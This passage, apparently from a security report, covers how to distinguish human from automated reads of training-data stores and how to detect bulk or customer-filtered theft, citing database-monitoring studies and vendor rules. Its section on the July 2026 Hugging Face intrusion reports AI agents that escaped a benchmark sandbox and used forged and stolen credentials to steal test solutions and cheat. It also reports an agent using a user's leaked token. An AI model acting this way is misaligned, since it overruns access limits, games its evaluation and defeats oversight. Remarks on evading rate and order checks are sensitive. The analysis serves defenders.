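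Singh and colleagues found that the gaps between requests seemed to follow a power law for both people and programs, in which short gaps are very common and longer ones become rarer at a predictable rate, with no typical length. They had expected a clearer difference, with people pausing irregularly and programs sending requests at regular intervals. The programs' gaps may be irregular partly because many programs send the next query when the previous one finishes, so the gaps vary with the queries' running times. Congestion on shared storage can similarly make a training program's reads uneven.

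Speed is more informative, at least at the extremes. SkyServer's largest session made 2.48 million requests in 140 hours, or about five per second for nearly six days, which no person could do by hand. Zhang and colleagues' limit of 30 queries in 30 minutes is much less convincing, because someone clicking around an interactive map could exceed it and a slow program could stay under it.

The hour of a read is much less useful for judging one account than for judging a crowd, as with the daily rhythm at Wikidata. An engineer may be working late or in another time zone, and people start many automated jobs during office hours. SkyServer's overall traffic peaked around midday and fell at weekends, even though programs made most of the requests.

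Repeated templates are probably the most useful of the signals that depend only on behaviour. SkyServer's largest session asked one question, how many objects lie in a given patch of sky, with about 2.4 million different pairs of numbers. Singh and colleagues compared the number of requests in a session with the number of distinct forms they took. Expressed so that a higher value means more variety, their measure is

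D = (distinct web commands + distinct query templates) / requests.

For that session, D is 2 divided by 2.48 million, or less than one in a million. Crawlers were expected to have high values, programs that copy data low ones, and people values in between. The extremes matched this expectation, but there was no clear break between people and programs. Wikidata's organic and robotic queries differed more sharply, with 72 to 79% of the organic queries being unique, compared with 21 to 33% of the robotic ones.

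Templates are harder to use in an object store, where most requests contain only a file name. Reads of shard-00001, shard-00002 and so on follow an obvious template, which shows that software generated the list of names. But a person who copies the folder with one command can produce the same pattern as a scheduled job, so the pattern doesn't show which of them started the reads.

Network origin is a stronger signal in a private training store than on a public website. Training jobs normally read from a known set of machines, so a read from a laptop on the office network would stand out. On the public internet, more than 1,000 of the address blocks in SkyServer's logs could be traced only to a registry in Amsterdam that did not disclose who was using them. One address can also hide a great deal of activity. Wikimedia Phabricator, the work tracker of Wikipedia's parent organisation, recorded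 an example in 2024 from Scholia, a tool that builds profiles of researchers from Wikidata. Over 90 days, 178 of Scholia's 28,918 network addresses, or 0.6%, accounted for 55% of its queries. Even in a private store, an unfamiliar address may come from remote work or a new cluster, and an intruder who controls a training machine will already have the right address.

A matching scheduled job is the best evidence that a read was routine, because the scheduler's record comes from a different system. If the scheduler lists a job on that machine, under that account, at that time and with that dataset as its input, a person is unlikely to have made the read by hand. A mismatch is weaker evidence of a problem, since an engineer may test a loader without the scheduler, or a job may read a file that its configuration does not list. None of the three studies had scheduler records, so they give no error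 rate for this check. The check also cannot detect an intruder who takes over a running job.

### Rules already in use

Commercial security products mostly check whether an identity is doing something unusual, which is easier to measure than whether a person or a program is using it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious AI Dataset Download* describes an alert for cloud storage. The product spends 30 days recording which identities normally access dataset files, then raises an alert if a different identity accesses one, even once. The alert has low severity, or medium if the identity is opening such files for the first time. It requires audit logs from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so an organisation that has not turned on read logging may never see it.

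This rule works well for detecting a stolen sales department login but poorly for a stolen data-loader account, which accesses dataset files every day. A new researcher's first week of work would probably trigger a false alarm, and a yearly audit might too. The documentation does not give a false-positive rate.

The alert's labels are also odd for a rule about downloads. Palo Alto Networks files it under data manipulation, lists changing the datasets as the attacker's goal, and tells investigators to look for changes. A thief who only copied the files would leave no changes to find. The company files its matching rule for model files, *Suspicious ML Model Download*, under the collection of data from cloud storage, which fits theft much better. That rule's standard version has an even lower severity, "informational".

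On Google's cloud, one account can temporarily act as another, which is called *impersonation* or *delegation*. Several such steps can form a chain, like the one in the invented log entry. Legitimate pipelines use these chains routinely, but an intruder can also use one to get from a weak account to an account that can read the training data. Google Cloud's *Privilege Escalation* rule reports unusual multistep chains as medium-severity findings. Each finding lists every account in the chain, with the original caller at the bottom.

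Although the finding's full name ends in "AI Data Access", it draws on the administrative logs of an AI service. It can show that somebody reached a powerful account by a strange route, but not which shards that account then read. It also may not settle whether a person or a program acted, since Google tells investigators to contact the owners of the final account and of the original caller and ask whether they did it.

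Google Cloud also has rules that flag activity from a long-dormant service account, use of AI services from a new country or region, and calls to an unfamiliar function. All three can happen in ordinary use, such as when a yearly job uses a dormant account, a company rents processors in a new region, or updated software calls a new function.

Datadog's rule comes closest to using signs of automation directly. It flags a default service account that uses a simple scripting tool such as curl, wget or python-requests. The rule covers administrative changes, not reads, although its title includes the words "data access". It would therefore not flag the invented entry even if loader-prod were a default account. It also depends on the client software's self-reported name, which an attacker can change with one setting.

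### Scripts and agents that work for people

All of these signals depend on people and programs behaving differently, but a great deal of reading involves both. Two of the busiest tools in the 2017 Wikidata logs belonged to Magnus Manske, who by that measure controlled about 41% of the traffic. The tools' queries were clearly robotic, but a person had written the tools, decided what they should fetch, and could change or stop them. Bielefeldt and colleagues acknowledge a grey area of browser applications that let a user schedule thousands of queries, and they recommend counting doubtful cases as robotic. That is sensible for a study of what people want from a database, but a security team might need to count them as human, since a person with a grudge can also schedule thousands of queries.

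AI agents make it even harder to tell programs from people because they do not need a fixed template. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model's error jumped overnight. The agent might open several hundred training samples under the researcher's login, choosing each one based on what it found in the last. The speed of the reads would suggest a program, but their variety and the account used would suggest a person. Unless the organisation gives agents separate identities, the log will attribute all of the reads to the researcher.

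Defenders use agents in much the same way. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, which included details of the stolen credentials. The agents took hours to do an analysis that would usually have taken days. An alarm for rapid automated reading of sensitive files could well have flagged these agents.

An agent may also use someone's credentials without that person's knowledge. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents needed a protein database file to finish a task during training. It could not find the file through ordinary searches, so it searched Hugging Face with an access token that a user had accidentally made public. Hugging Face's records would presumably list a search like that under the user's name, even though the user had not made the request and no person at OpenAI had told the agent to use the token.

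### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July intrusion is the clearest public case of an unauthorised automated reader at a company that stores AI data. OpenAI's agents had escaped from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and got into Hugging Face through the systems that process datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which concludes that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions.

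Accounts of what the agents reached have become more detailed since Hugging Face's first disclosure on 16 July. In a later timeline, the company said that the agents accessed no customer content other than five datasets, which it linked to ExploitGym and a related project, CyberGym, based on the datasets' names and files. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company's report, which said more firmly that the five datasets held the challenge solutions. The agents also read some operational records about searches on the dataset server.

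OpenAI's report adds several items:

- a private CyberGym archive of 16 MB
- a private CyberGym file of 731 MB from a user's account
- a small number of rows from a private dataset
- ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models
- four of Hugging Face's private code repositories

Some of these items probably belong to the five datasets, but the two companies do not use a common list. Most of the data was test material. Neither company reports that a training corpus was stolen, so the case is better evidence about automated readers than about training data theft.

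The intrusion would have been difficult to recognise from any one of the signals above. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, which could legitimately read datasets. They used real credentials and, in one case, a forged token that the system accepted. They also used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network, which made network origin a less reliable signal. The activity continued through a weekend, but automated dataset processing also runs through weekends.

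Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 per hour. A single account working at that rate would have exceeded Zhang and colleagues' limit of 30 requests in 30 minutes. Spread evenly over 41 machines, the same rate comes to about two actions per machine every half hour, well under the limit. The real activity was surely less even, and many of the actions were commands that read no customer data. But a control program on the compromised machines checked for new instructions very regularly, every five seconds.

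Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the company detected the intrusion from a correlation among several alerts. To reconstruct the events, it also needed logs from outside its own platform. It recovered some of the agents' records from an external machine they had used as a base, and matched these with its own records from the dataset processors.

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own servers led it to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

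## How is a download of the whole dataset recognised?

Copying a dataset is a simpler job than training on it. A copying program lists the files, fetches each one once and stops. It tends to leave six signs:

- high coverage
- reads in the order in which the store lists the files
- one machine reading what many workers would normally share
- a speed above what the processors can consume
- an unfamiliar destination
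- no training activity alongside the reads

Approved jobs sometimes produce each of these signs. The published measurements come mostly from databases and company networks, so applying them to a training store is an inference.

### Coverage, order and machines

A bulk download has a coverage near 100%, whether a monitor counts records or bytes, but so does a data loader that completes an epoch of training. Coverage is therefore useful mainly for monitoring readers who normally see little of the data. For example, an annotator who usually opens a few hundred documents would be very conspicuous if they suddenly read 5% of a web-scale dataset.

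Counting by machine is more informative. If W workers share a dataset and the program reshuffles it every epoch, the average share of the records that one worker has read after E epochs is

coverage of one worker = 1 − (1 − 1/W)^E.

With 16 workers, each worker has read about 6% of the dataset after one epoch, 48% after ten and 99.7% after 90. If each machine runs one worker, a machine that has read everything by the end of the first epoch has read 16 times its share. The formula assumes that machines fetch only their own records, so it doesn't hold for jobs like the one on Frontier that copies the dataset to every machine's own drive.

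Listing order is easy to measure because the monitor needs only the file names. In a dataset of 1,000 shards, a copy in listing order contains 999 pairs of consecutive reads where the second file comes next on the list. A random order contains about one such pair on average. Real copying tools often fetch several files at once, which scrambles the order a little, so a monitor would also have to count pairs of files that are close together on the list. A thief can defeat the check by shuffling the list first, which takes one extra command.

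### What a speed limit catches

Copying a 10 TB dataset over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 2.2 hours. Reading the same amount at 27 MB per second, the pace of the ZAYA1 training run, takes about 4.3 days.

| Speed | Time for 10 TB | Legitimate read at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 MB/s | 4.3 days | The whole ZAYA1 training run |
| 570 MB/s | 4.9 hours | Staging a 687 GB dataset in 20 minutes |
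| 1.25 GB/s (10 Gbit/s) | 2.2 hours | Any approved transfer that fills the connection |
| 4.69 GB/s | 36 minutes | Data arriving at one machine that trains a recommendation model at Meta |

If the owner of a text dataset set an alarm at 100 MB per second, the alarm would catch the 2.2-hour copy almost at once, but it would also go off whenever a job staged its data. It would miss a thief who limited the copying program to 90 MB per second and finished in 31 hours. It would also miss a thief who matched the training run's 27 MB per second under the same account, because the total would only rise to 54 MB per second. A thief willing to take months could copy much more slowly.

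The alarm also has to reach somebody quickly, because a report that an analyst reads the next morning comes too late to stop a copy that takes 2.2 hours. Powell (2019), in *Malicious Overtones*, cites industry figures for 2017 in which most exfiltration lasted minutes to hours, while the average breach took 191 days to detect.

A better test may be to compare the data read with the training done. ZAYA1 needed 64 MiB for each 2.5-second step, so in 8,000 seconds it could complete 3,200 steps and use about 215 GB. If the job's account read 10 TB in that time, it read about 47 times what the training needed. As a general rule,

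D ≤ n × g + B + R,

where D is the number of bytes read from the store, n is the number of steps completed, g is the number of bytes needed per step, B is the space available for data fetched early, and R is the amount reread after failures. The rule can also catch the patient thief, because after 4.3 days the account would have read 20 TB for 10 TB of training. It needs adjusting for each system, since several GPUs may fetch the same mini-batch. It is an inference from how training works, and its false-positive rate is unknown.

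A real training run takes training steps, keeps the GPUs busy and saves checkpoints, while a bulk download does none of these. But ZAYA1's repacking machines also read data without training on it, as does any job that crashes before its first step. A thief could start a small training job as cover, though this would use GPU time and appear in the scheduler's records.

### Where the data goes

The store's access log records which machine asked for the data, but the data may end up elsewhere. An intruder can copy shards to an ordinary training machine, whose address is familiar, and send them out from there. An investigator needs network records to see that second transfer.

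Powell tested a way of finding theft in such records without reading the contents, so it also works on encrypted traffic. The method counts the bytes that one machine sends to and receives from each remote system over time, and measures how regularly the traffic rises and falls. A set of classifiers is trained on these patterns in normal traffic alone and flags connections that do not fit. The method wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal connections.

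Powell tested the method on simulated thefts, and the results depended heavily on the machine. On a workstation, the method generally missed only brief transfers that used few connections and brought in more data than they sent out, and such transfers are ill-suited to stealing a large dataset. It performed poorly on a web server, because web servers normally send out a lot of data. Data stores do too, so the method would probably work better on an engineer's laptop than on the store itself, where a simple list of approved destinations may be more useful.

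### Comparing the log with a predicted trace

A seed fixes the order in which a shuffled training job reads its data, so a defender could list the expected reads in advance and look for reads that are not on the list. Dryden and colleagues used this predictability only to fetch and cache data faster, so its use for security is an inference.

*DBSAFE* (Sallam, Bertino and colleagues, 2017) is a precedent from database security. It describes software that analyses a program in advance to work out exactly which database queries it should send for a given input. The software treats any difference between those queries and the ones the program actually sends as an anomaly.

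For a training job, the comparison could work like this:

1. Save the seed, dataset version, number of workers, mini-batch size and software version when the job starts.
2. Run the shuffle again without the training, to produce each worker's expected trace.
3. Convert the record numbers into file names and positions within the files, because the store logs those.
4. Match each logged read with an expected one and examine what is left over.

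In the earlier example with 12 records and three workers, worker 0 should read F, I, D and B in epoch 0, and H first in epoch 1. Several harmless events would change the log.

| Event on worker 0's machine | Logged reads | Difference from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal epoch | F I D B | None |
| Retry after a lost connection | F I I D B | I appears twice |
| Prefetching | F I D B H | H is early |
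| Crash after step 4, restart from step 2 | F I D B D B | D and B appear twice |
| I comes from another worker's memory | F D B | I is missing |
| Bulk download during the epoch | F I D B, then A to L | Eight records belong to other workers or to a later epoch |

Repeats and gaps are therefore weak evidence. A genuine retry normally follows a failed or incomplete response, which the log may also show, and a restart should match the scheduler's records. Records that were not due on that machine are much better evidence. A defender could measure

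U = (distinct records not due on that machine) / (distinct records read).

In the bulk download, U is 8/12, or 67%. With 16 workers it would be about 94%, since each worker is supposed to read only a sixteenth of the records in an epoch.

The defender should compare a worker's reads only with the photographs due on that worker soon, looking no further ahead than the data loader is allowed to prefetch. Over the 90 epochs of the ImageNet example, nearly every photograph is due on every worker at some point, so a comparison over the whole run would find almost nothing. If a job restarts with a different number of workers, the defender also has to compute a new prediction from that point.

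The log also needs to record the position of each read within its file, or at least the number of bytes sent. Worker 0's four records lie in all three shards, so a log of shard names alone would list the same files for normal training and for the copy.

Caching could also make it harder to predict which machine contacts the store if samples move between the workers' caches during training, as Dryden and colleagues propose. For jobs whose mixture changes as they run, a saved record of the samples used, like the one in the Qwen audio project, could replace the prediction.

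### DBSAFE and its test

Nobody can compute in advance what a person will read, so a monitor has to learn it from past behaviour. DBSAFE, built by researchers at Purdue University and the defence company Northrop Grumman, does this for relational databases, which keep data in linked tables. It keeps a profile for each *role* (a set of permissions for a kind of work) rather than each user, because an organisation has far fewer roles than users.

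The system records four features of every query:

- the command, such as reading or inserting rows
- the tables involved
- the columns returned
- the *selectivity* for each table, which is the share of the table that the query is expected to return

A query with high selectivity returns a large share of the table. DBSAFE sorts selectivity into three bands: small (up to a third of the table), medium (between one and two thirds) and large (more than two thirds). A query for one student's record falls in the small band, and a query for every student's record falls in the large one.

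The estimate comes from the part of the database that plans how to run each query, so DBSAFE can raise an alarm before any data leaves. The prototype monitored queries but did not block them. The bands are also so wide that someone who takes 30% of a table falls in the same band as someone who looks up a single row.

Sallam and colleagues tried two classifiers. The *binary classifier* flags a query if any of its features never appeared in the role's training data. The *naive Bayesian classifier* works out which role was most likely to send the query. For each role r it computes

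score(r) = P(r) × P(command | r) × ∏ [P(columns from table i | r) × P(band for table i | r)].

P(r) is the share of past queries that came from that role, and the product runs over all the tables. The classifier flags the query if the role with the highest score is not the user's own.

This test is poorly suited to detecting bulk downloads. A query can be unlike anything the role has done before and still pass, as long as it is even less typical of the other roles. If only one role normally uses a table, a member of that role might copy the whole table without raising an alarm. DBSAFE separately warns when a query returns a column that the role has never used, but a thief who takes every row of the usual columns would not trigger that warning.

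The team tested the system over several weeks in the summer of 2014. They took the structure of a real government medical database and filled it with artificial records. A Blue Team guarded the database. A Red Team did ordinary work on it, while a few of its members, unknown to the Blue Team, tried to steal data. A third team supervised the test and recorded the measurements. Software added a stream of harmless queries and a stream of malicious ones. Some of the malicious queries read very sensitive columns, such as social security and passport numbers, and others created new users.

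The Blue Team first worked without DBSAFE and recognised none of the theft attempts, even though the test used few different queries and left long gaps between them. With DBSAFE, both classifiers detected malicious queries well, but Sallam and colleagues call the number of false alarms "unacceptably high".

| Classifier | Legitimate queries correctly passed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian, counting warnings as alarms | 68.36% | 31.64% |
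| Binary | 29.53% | 70.47% |

Sallam and colleagues blame the training data, which covered too few of the columns that legitimate queries usually return. The binary classifier was affected more because it flags even small variations. If a role's past queries returned only student numbers, a query for student numbers and departments counts as an anomaly.

In further experiments on synthetic data, the Bayesian classifier also made errors because roles had very unequal amounts of training data and because they shared many queries. In a database with ten tables and five roles, it always flagged a role's queries if that role's log was less than a tenth as long as the longest one and the roles had more than 10% of their queries in common. Proposed remedies include repeating queries from the short logs and letting the classifier assign one query to several roles.

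The explanation is plausible, but the paper says that the team had already used the harmless background queries for training, so the binary classifier should not have flagged them. The Red Team's ordinary work may have caused many of the false alarms. The reported totals of processed queries also differ between the two classifiers, although both received the same stream.

The malicious queries in the test targeted sensitive columns and user accounts, so the test gives little evidence about whether the selectivity bands can catch a copy of a whole table. In a training store, a data loader's normal queries would also fall in the large band. New columns would cause false alarms, because teams like Meta's add them constantly and the binary classifier would flag a role's first use of each.

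### Approved jobs that copy everything

Four kinds of legitimate work can read a whole dataset at high speed, usually in listing order. They differ mainly in where the data goes and what happens next.

| Job | Usual destination | What should happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Drives in the computing cluster | Training starts on the same machines |
| Backup | A backup store, often at another site | The same job runs again on schedule |
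| Migration | New storage | Other jobs start reading from the new location |
| Re-tokenisation | The same store, as new shards | New shards of a predictable size appear |

The last check can be fairly precise. At Olmo 3's ratio of about 4.5 bytes of text per token, 10 TB of text contains about 2.2 trillion tokens, which take up 8.9 TB at four bytes each. A re-tokenisation job that reads 10 TB and writes almost nothing therefore needs an explanation. Migration is harder to check because it is meant to copy data to a new destination. An investigator may have to rely on the approval record until other jobs start using the new copy.

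Backups are regular enough that a detector can learn their normal pattern. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how much this helps in a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation included 39 bulk thefts: 15 exports of whole database tables, 10 full scans of another kind of database, and 14 bursts of copying between data centres. No detector that kept false alarms to a workable number found any of these thefts.

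Canale then added a baseline for the number of rows that each account reads from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for bytes moved between data centres. The score is

z = (log x − μ) / σ,

where x is the new amount, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of past amounts. Suppose an account reads about 1 million rows an hour, except during a nightly four-hour backup, when it reads 30 million. Let σ be 0.2 within each period, using base-10 logarithms. If a thief uses the account to read 30 million rows at noon, the score is 7.4 against other noons but only about 2.1 against all hours of the day. Every hour of the nightly backup also scores 2.1 against all hours, so no threshold could separate the theft from the backup.

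The simulation showed the same effect. Baselines that took account of the hour found 29 of the 39 thefts and added no false alarms, while those that ignored it found 24 and raised 10 false alarms, all from nightly backups. The gap in detection was largest for copying between data centres, where the hourly baselines found 7 of 14 cases and the others found 2.

Canale designed the baselines after seeing which thefts the other detectors had missed, so 29 out of 39 is probably optimistic. In longer simulations with delayed logs and changing workloads, the hourly version found 17 of 27 thefts. The simulated company also logged every system, which real companies rarely do. A thief could also read the data during the backup. In the invented example, reading another 30 million rows then would raise the score only to 1.5.

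### The thefts from Snowflake customers

In spring 2024, thieves copied data from many customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. They logged in with the customers' stolen passwords. Duo's *Mandiant 165 Snowflake Customers Potentially Exposed in Wider Campaign* reports that Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 organisations that might have lost data.

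Mandiant traced the activity back to at least 14 April, according to TechTarget. Its first clue came from outside the databases, in intelligence it received that month about stolen records. Investigators later traced the records to one customer's Snowflake account (SiliconANGLE, 2024). According to Cybersecurity Dive, Snowflake said it learned of the thefts on 23 May, more than five weeks after they began.

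In June, Mandiant (2024) published a guide to searching Snowflake's logs, based on its investigations. The thieves first ran commands that listed what a stolen account could read. The number of different tables the account opened then rose sharply, and investigators found several thousand duplicate queries spread over three days. In one investigation, the thieves explored with a database browser called DBeaver, ran more precise queries with a Java program, and made the large copies with SnowSQL, Snowflake's own command-line tool.

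Mandiant's guide recommends comparing each account's activity with its own average, because a thief's activity can otherwise be hard to notice beside that of a busy service account. For example, an analyst who normally opens 5 tables a day might open 200, while a service account goes from 2,000 to 2,200. Both counts rise by about 200, but the analyst is at 4,000% of their average and the service account is at 110%. The guide advises against grouping by username when looking for duplicate queries, since the real owner of a stolen account may also run recurring queries.

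Ordinary automation still produced most of the noise. Backups used some of the same commands as the thieves, and uncompromised accounts had used SnowSQL the year before. In a search for unusually long queries, excluding the two noisiest client programs, one of which was Snowflake's standard Python connector, cut the results from 60,000 to about 500. Excluding them was a reasonable way to find these thieves, but it would have hidden a thief who used the Python connector.

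The most obvious signal is the amount of data sent, but after talking to Snowflake, Mandiant warned that the logged counts of bytes sent over the network were not entirely accurate. It advised against using them to tell a client how much data had left, and suggested looking at the number of rows that queries produced. The logs can also show where data went. Snowflake customers can export data through a named storage location, called a stage, and the logs keep the web address of an external stage even after somebody deletes the stage.

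The guide gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for any of its searches, and its search for duplicate queries starts from network addresses that investigators already know to be hostile. Training stores are also used differently from Snowflake customers' databases. A data-loader account would already have been opening every shard before it was stolen, so the theft might not produce the jump in the number of tables accessed that Mandiant found so distinctive.

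## How is a query filtered by topic, customer or sensitivity recognised?

A thief who wants only one customer's data doesn't need to take much. Suppose a store holds a million support conversations and one customer owns 5,000 of them, or 0.5%. At 10 kB each they come to 50 MB, which the ZAYA1 training run reads about every two seconds, so a limit on read speed would not catch the copy. A limit on the share of the store read would have to be below 0.5%, which would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. DBSAFE's selectivity bands would put the query in the same class as a lookup of one conversation.

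The theft does change the mix of records read, though. The thief reads only one customer's records, while most readers of a large store read records from more than one. A monitor can measure this mix even when the read is small.

### Testing for a skewed mix

Start with a reader who ought to see a random sample, such as an annotator who checks the quality of the conversations. If the annotator reads 2,000 of them, the expected number from the 0.5% customer is

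2,000 × 0.005 = 10,

and the standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves the count from 10, is

√(2,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 3.2.

A count of 7 or 14 conversations from that customer would be unremarkable. A count of 40 is more than nine standard deviations above the expected number, and random sampling would produce one that large less than once in a trillion reads of this size. Yet the annotator has read only 0.2% of the store and 0.8% of that customer's conversations.

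In practice a monitor would check every customer, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose 200 customers each own 0.5% of the store, and the alarm goes off when a read includes 20 records from any one customer, about three standard deviations above the average. Roughly half of all innocent random reads would then set it off. With the threshold at 40 records, the alarm would almost never go off by chance.

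The calculation also assumes that a program reads records in random order. If the store writes each day's uploads into one shard and the customer uploads once a week, some shards will hold hundreds of the customer's conversations and most will hold none. A program that reads one of the fuller shards from start to finish will read more than 40 of them without using a filter. For such a program, the monitor should compare the records read with the contents of the shards the program opened, not with the whole store.

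*Relative entropy* extends the test to any number of categories:

D = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the read that falls in category i, and qᵢ is the share that the monitor expected. D is zero when the actual and expected shares match, and rises as they diverge. Suppose there are two categories, the customer expected to make up 0.5% of the read and everyone else. D is then about 0.019 bits for the read with 40 of the customer's records, and 7.6 bits for a read that contains only that customer's records.

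Relative entropy summarises the skew across all categories in a single number, but it can hide a small skew. For k categories and n records, chance alone produces an average of about (k − 1) / (2n × ln 2) bits. With 200 equal customers and 2,000 records, that is 0.072 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Thirty extra records from one customer add only 0.019 bits, or about two and a half standard deviations, whereas counting that customer's records directly gives more than nine. Relative entropy is better suited to a shift across many categories, such as a read that favours every customer in one industry. It becomes infinite if the read includes a category missing from the baseline, so a monitor has to give each category a small starting share in the baseline.

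Privacy researchers already make similar comparisons. Eng (2020), in *tkl-Score*, lists relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler distance, among the ways to test whether a group of records resembles the whole table. This matters for privacy because if everyone in a group of similar people has the same disease, knowing that somebody belongs to the group reveals the diagnosis. For categories such as disease, Eng's worked example uses a simpler measure, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. That measure ranges from 0 to 1, but it works poorly for rare customers. A rise from 0.5% to 2% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 51.5%, although in a read of 2,000 records chance could easily cause the second and would almost never cause the first. Eng wanted to decide what data is safe to share, so applying these measures to theft is an inference.

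### Why wording is a poor guide

A database query has to describe the records the reader wants, so a monitor could look for a filter in the query itself. Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues (2010) argue in *A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems* that this works badly and that a monitor should examine the results instead.

Suppose one query asks for products that cost exactly 100 and weigh more than 80, and another asks for products that cost more than 100 and weigh exactly 80. Both use the same command, table and columns, so a detector that records only those features can't tell them apart, although they return quite different products. Conversely, adding a pointless condition, such as that the product must have a name, changes the query's features but not the rows it returns. Better analysis of the wording can't fully solve this, because no general procedure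 can decide whether any two queries are equivalent.

Customer filters are an extreme case, since queries for customer 17 and customer 42 may differ only in the number. Many log tools deliberately ignore such differences. Kul, Luong and colleagues (2016), in *Summarizing Large Query Logs in Ettu*, worked with a large US bank's log of nearly 17 million queries from 19 hours, too many for an analyst to read. Their software, Ettu, can reduce queries to templates, as the Wikidata researchers did, and group those with similar structure. An analyst can then mark common patterns as safe and skip them. If "look up one customer" is marked safe, the analyst also skips a thief's lookups of one customer. Ettu can keep the original value as an additional feature, which would help, but then every customer number adds another feature.

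Kul and colleagues use a query's structure as a proxy for its author's intent, while Mathew and colleagues call a query's wording a poor guide to intent. The two papers share an author, Shambhu Upadhyaya of the University at Buffalo. Structure is probably good enough for summarising millions of routine queries, but a filtered extraction may have exactly the same structure as a routine query.

### Summarising what a query returned

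Mathew and colleagues summarise the result of each query as a fixed-length list of numbers. For each numeric column in the database, the list holds the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the values returned. For each text column, it holds the number of values returned and the number of distinct values. Because the list's length doesn't depend on how many rows a query returns, a monitor can compare any two queries.

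If an account normally fetches 50 conversations from 50 customers, the customer column contributes the numbers 50 and 50. If it then fetches 50 conversations from one customer, the column contributes 50 and 1, an obvious change.

The paper sorts unusual queries by how they differ from normal ones and predicts which kind of detector will catch each. The examples below all use a table of products.

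| Type | Difference from a normal query | Example | Wording-based detector | Result-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different columns and rows | A user who normally asks for prices asks for product types | Catches it | Catches it |
| 2a | Similar columns, different rows, different wording | A new condition on product type | Catches it | Catches it |
| 2b | Similar columns, different rows, similar wording | "Cost equals 100" becomes "cost does not equal 100" | Misses it | Catches it |
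| 3a | Same rows and meaning, different wording | A pointless extra condition | False alarm | Correctly passes it |
| 3b | Same rows, different meaning | A request for all products, when all cost under 100 | Catches it | Misses it |

In type 3b, a user who had already asked for products priced under 100 would learn that nothing in the table costs more. Mathew and colleagues consider this rare, because a thief can't usually predict that two queries will return the same rows. Most customer filters belong to type 2b.

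### The graduate-admissions test

The team tested the idea on GradVote, a web application a university was using for graduate admissions. Its database had 20 tables and 39 views (saved queries that behave like tables). The researchers had tens of thousands of real queries, each labelled with the user's name and role (chair, faculty or staff). Their software sat between the application and the database and could observe both queries and results. It ignored queries the application sent for every user, such as a request for the list of current users. For this database, the summary of each result contained 1,638 numbers.

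The comparison used three versions of an earlier method based on a query's wording. The least detailed version recorded five numbers per query, mostly counts of tables and columns. The most detailed recorded which columns each part of the query named.

Both approaches usually identified which role a query came from. The best wording-based accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, depending on which two roles the test compared, and the best result-based accuracy ranged from 95.5% to 99%. These figures are for type 1, where the columns themselves reveal a lot about the role.

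For type 2b there were no real examples, so the researchers made some by changing operators and values in normal queries. In one, they changed an AND to an OR in a search for applicants by review status. They then tried two ways of deciding whether a query was abnormal. The *distance rule* treats each query as a point and measures how far it lies from the average normal query:

distance = √Σ(xᵢ − μᵢ)²

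where xᵢ is the query's i-th number and μᵢ is the average of that number over normal queries. The *single-measure rule* looks at each number separately and flags the query if any of them strays too far:

|xᵢ − μᵢ| > 3σᵢ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that number over normal queries. The distance rule also used a limit of three standard deviations.

| Rule | What it examined | Altered queries caught | False-positive rate |
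|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Wording | 18–26% | 12–16% |
| Distance | Results | 84% | 10.5% |
| Single measure | Wording | 0–18% | 0–5% |
| Single measure | Results | 87% | 22.6% |

The gap in detection rates between wording and results is far too large to be luck, but the smaller differences are less certain. The rates for results all match whole numbers of queries out of 31, and those for wording match whole numbers out of 34, so the researchers probably tested only about 30 altered queries. The difference between 84% and 87% would then be one query.

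The altered queries may also have been easier to catch than a real theft. In the AND example, as printed, the normal query selects applicants whose review status equals two different values at once. That is impossible, so the query returns nothing, while its altered version returns a great many rows. A thief who replaces one customer with another makes a much smaller change.

Mathew and colleagues call the false-positive rates of the single-measure rule "still too high". The rule checks 1,638 numbers, so an innocent query has many chances to look unusual on at least one. Checking only 20 randomly chosen rows of each result reduced the false-positive rate to 15% and still caught 87% of the altered queries.

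The single-measure rule also still caught 87% when it checked only the first ten rows, while the distance rule's rate dropped to 6%. Many GradVote queries sorted their results, so the first rows were not typical of the rest. The single-measure rule flags a query if any one measure is abnormal, and sorting rarely hides every abnormal measure. A monitor that needs only ten rows could stop a query before most of the data leaves, but with five rows the rule caught only 13%.

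The paper also assumes that the database doesn't change. A team that keeps adding training data would have to periodically rerun old legitimate queries and recompute what normal results look like.

Mathew and colleagues argue that a thief can evade a result-based detector only by fetching data statistically similar to what the thief could already access, which would make evasion pointless. This seems too optimistic for text columns. For a read of fifty conversations from customer 17, the summary records 50 values and 1 distinct value in the customer column, and it records the same for fifty from customer 42. Unless some other column differs, the two summaries match, and a support worker could move from their own customer to a more valuable one without triggering either rule. The summary also misses the earlier skewed sample, because a normal read of 2,000 conversations and one with 40 from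 the same customer would both normally contain 2,000 values and 200 different customers. To catch either theft, the monitor has to count the conversations read from each customer.

### Customer filters

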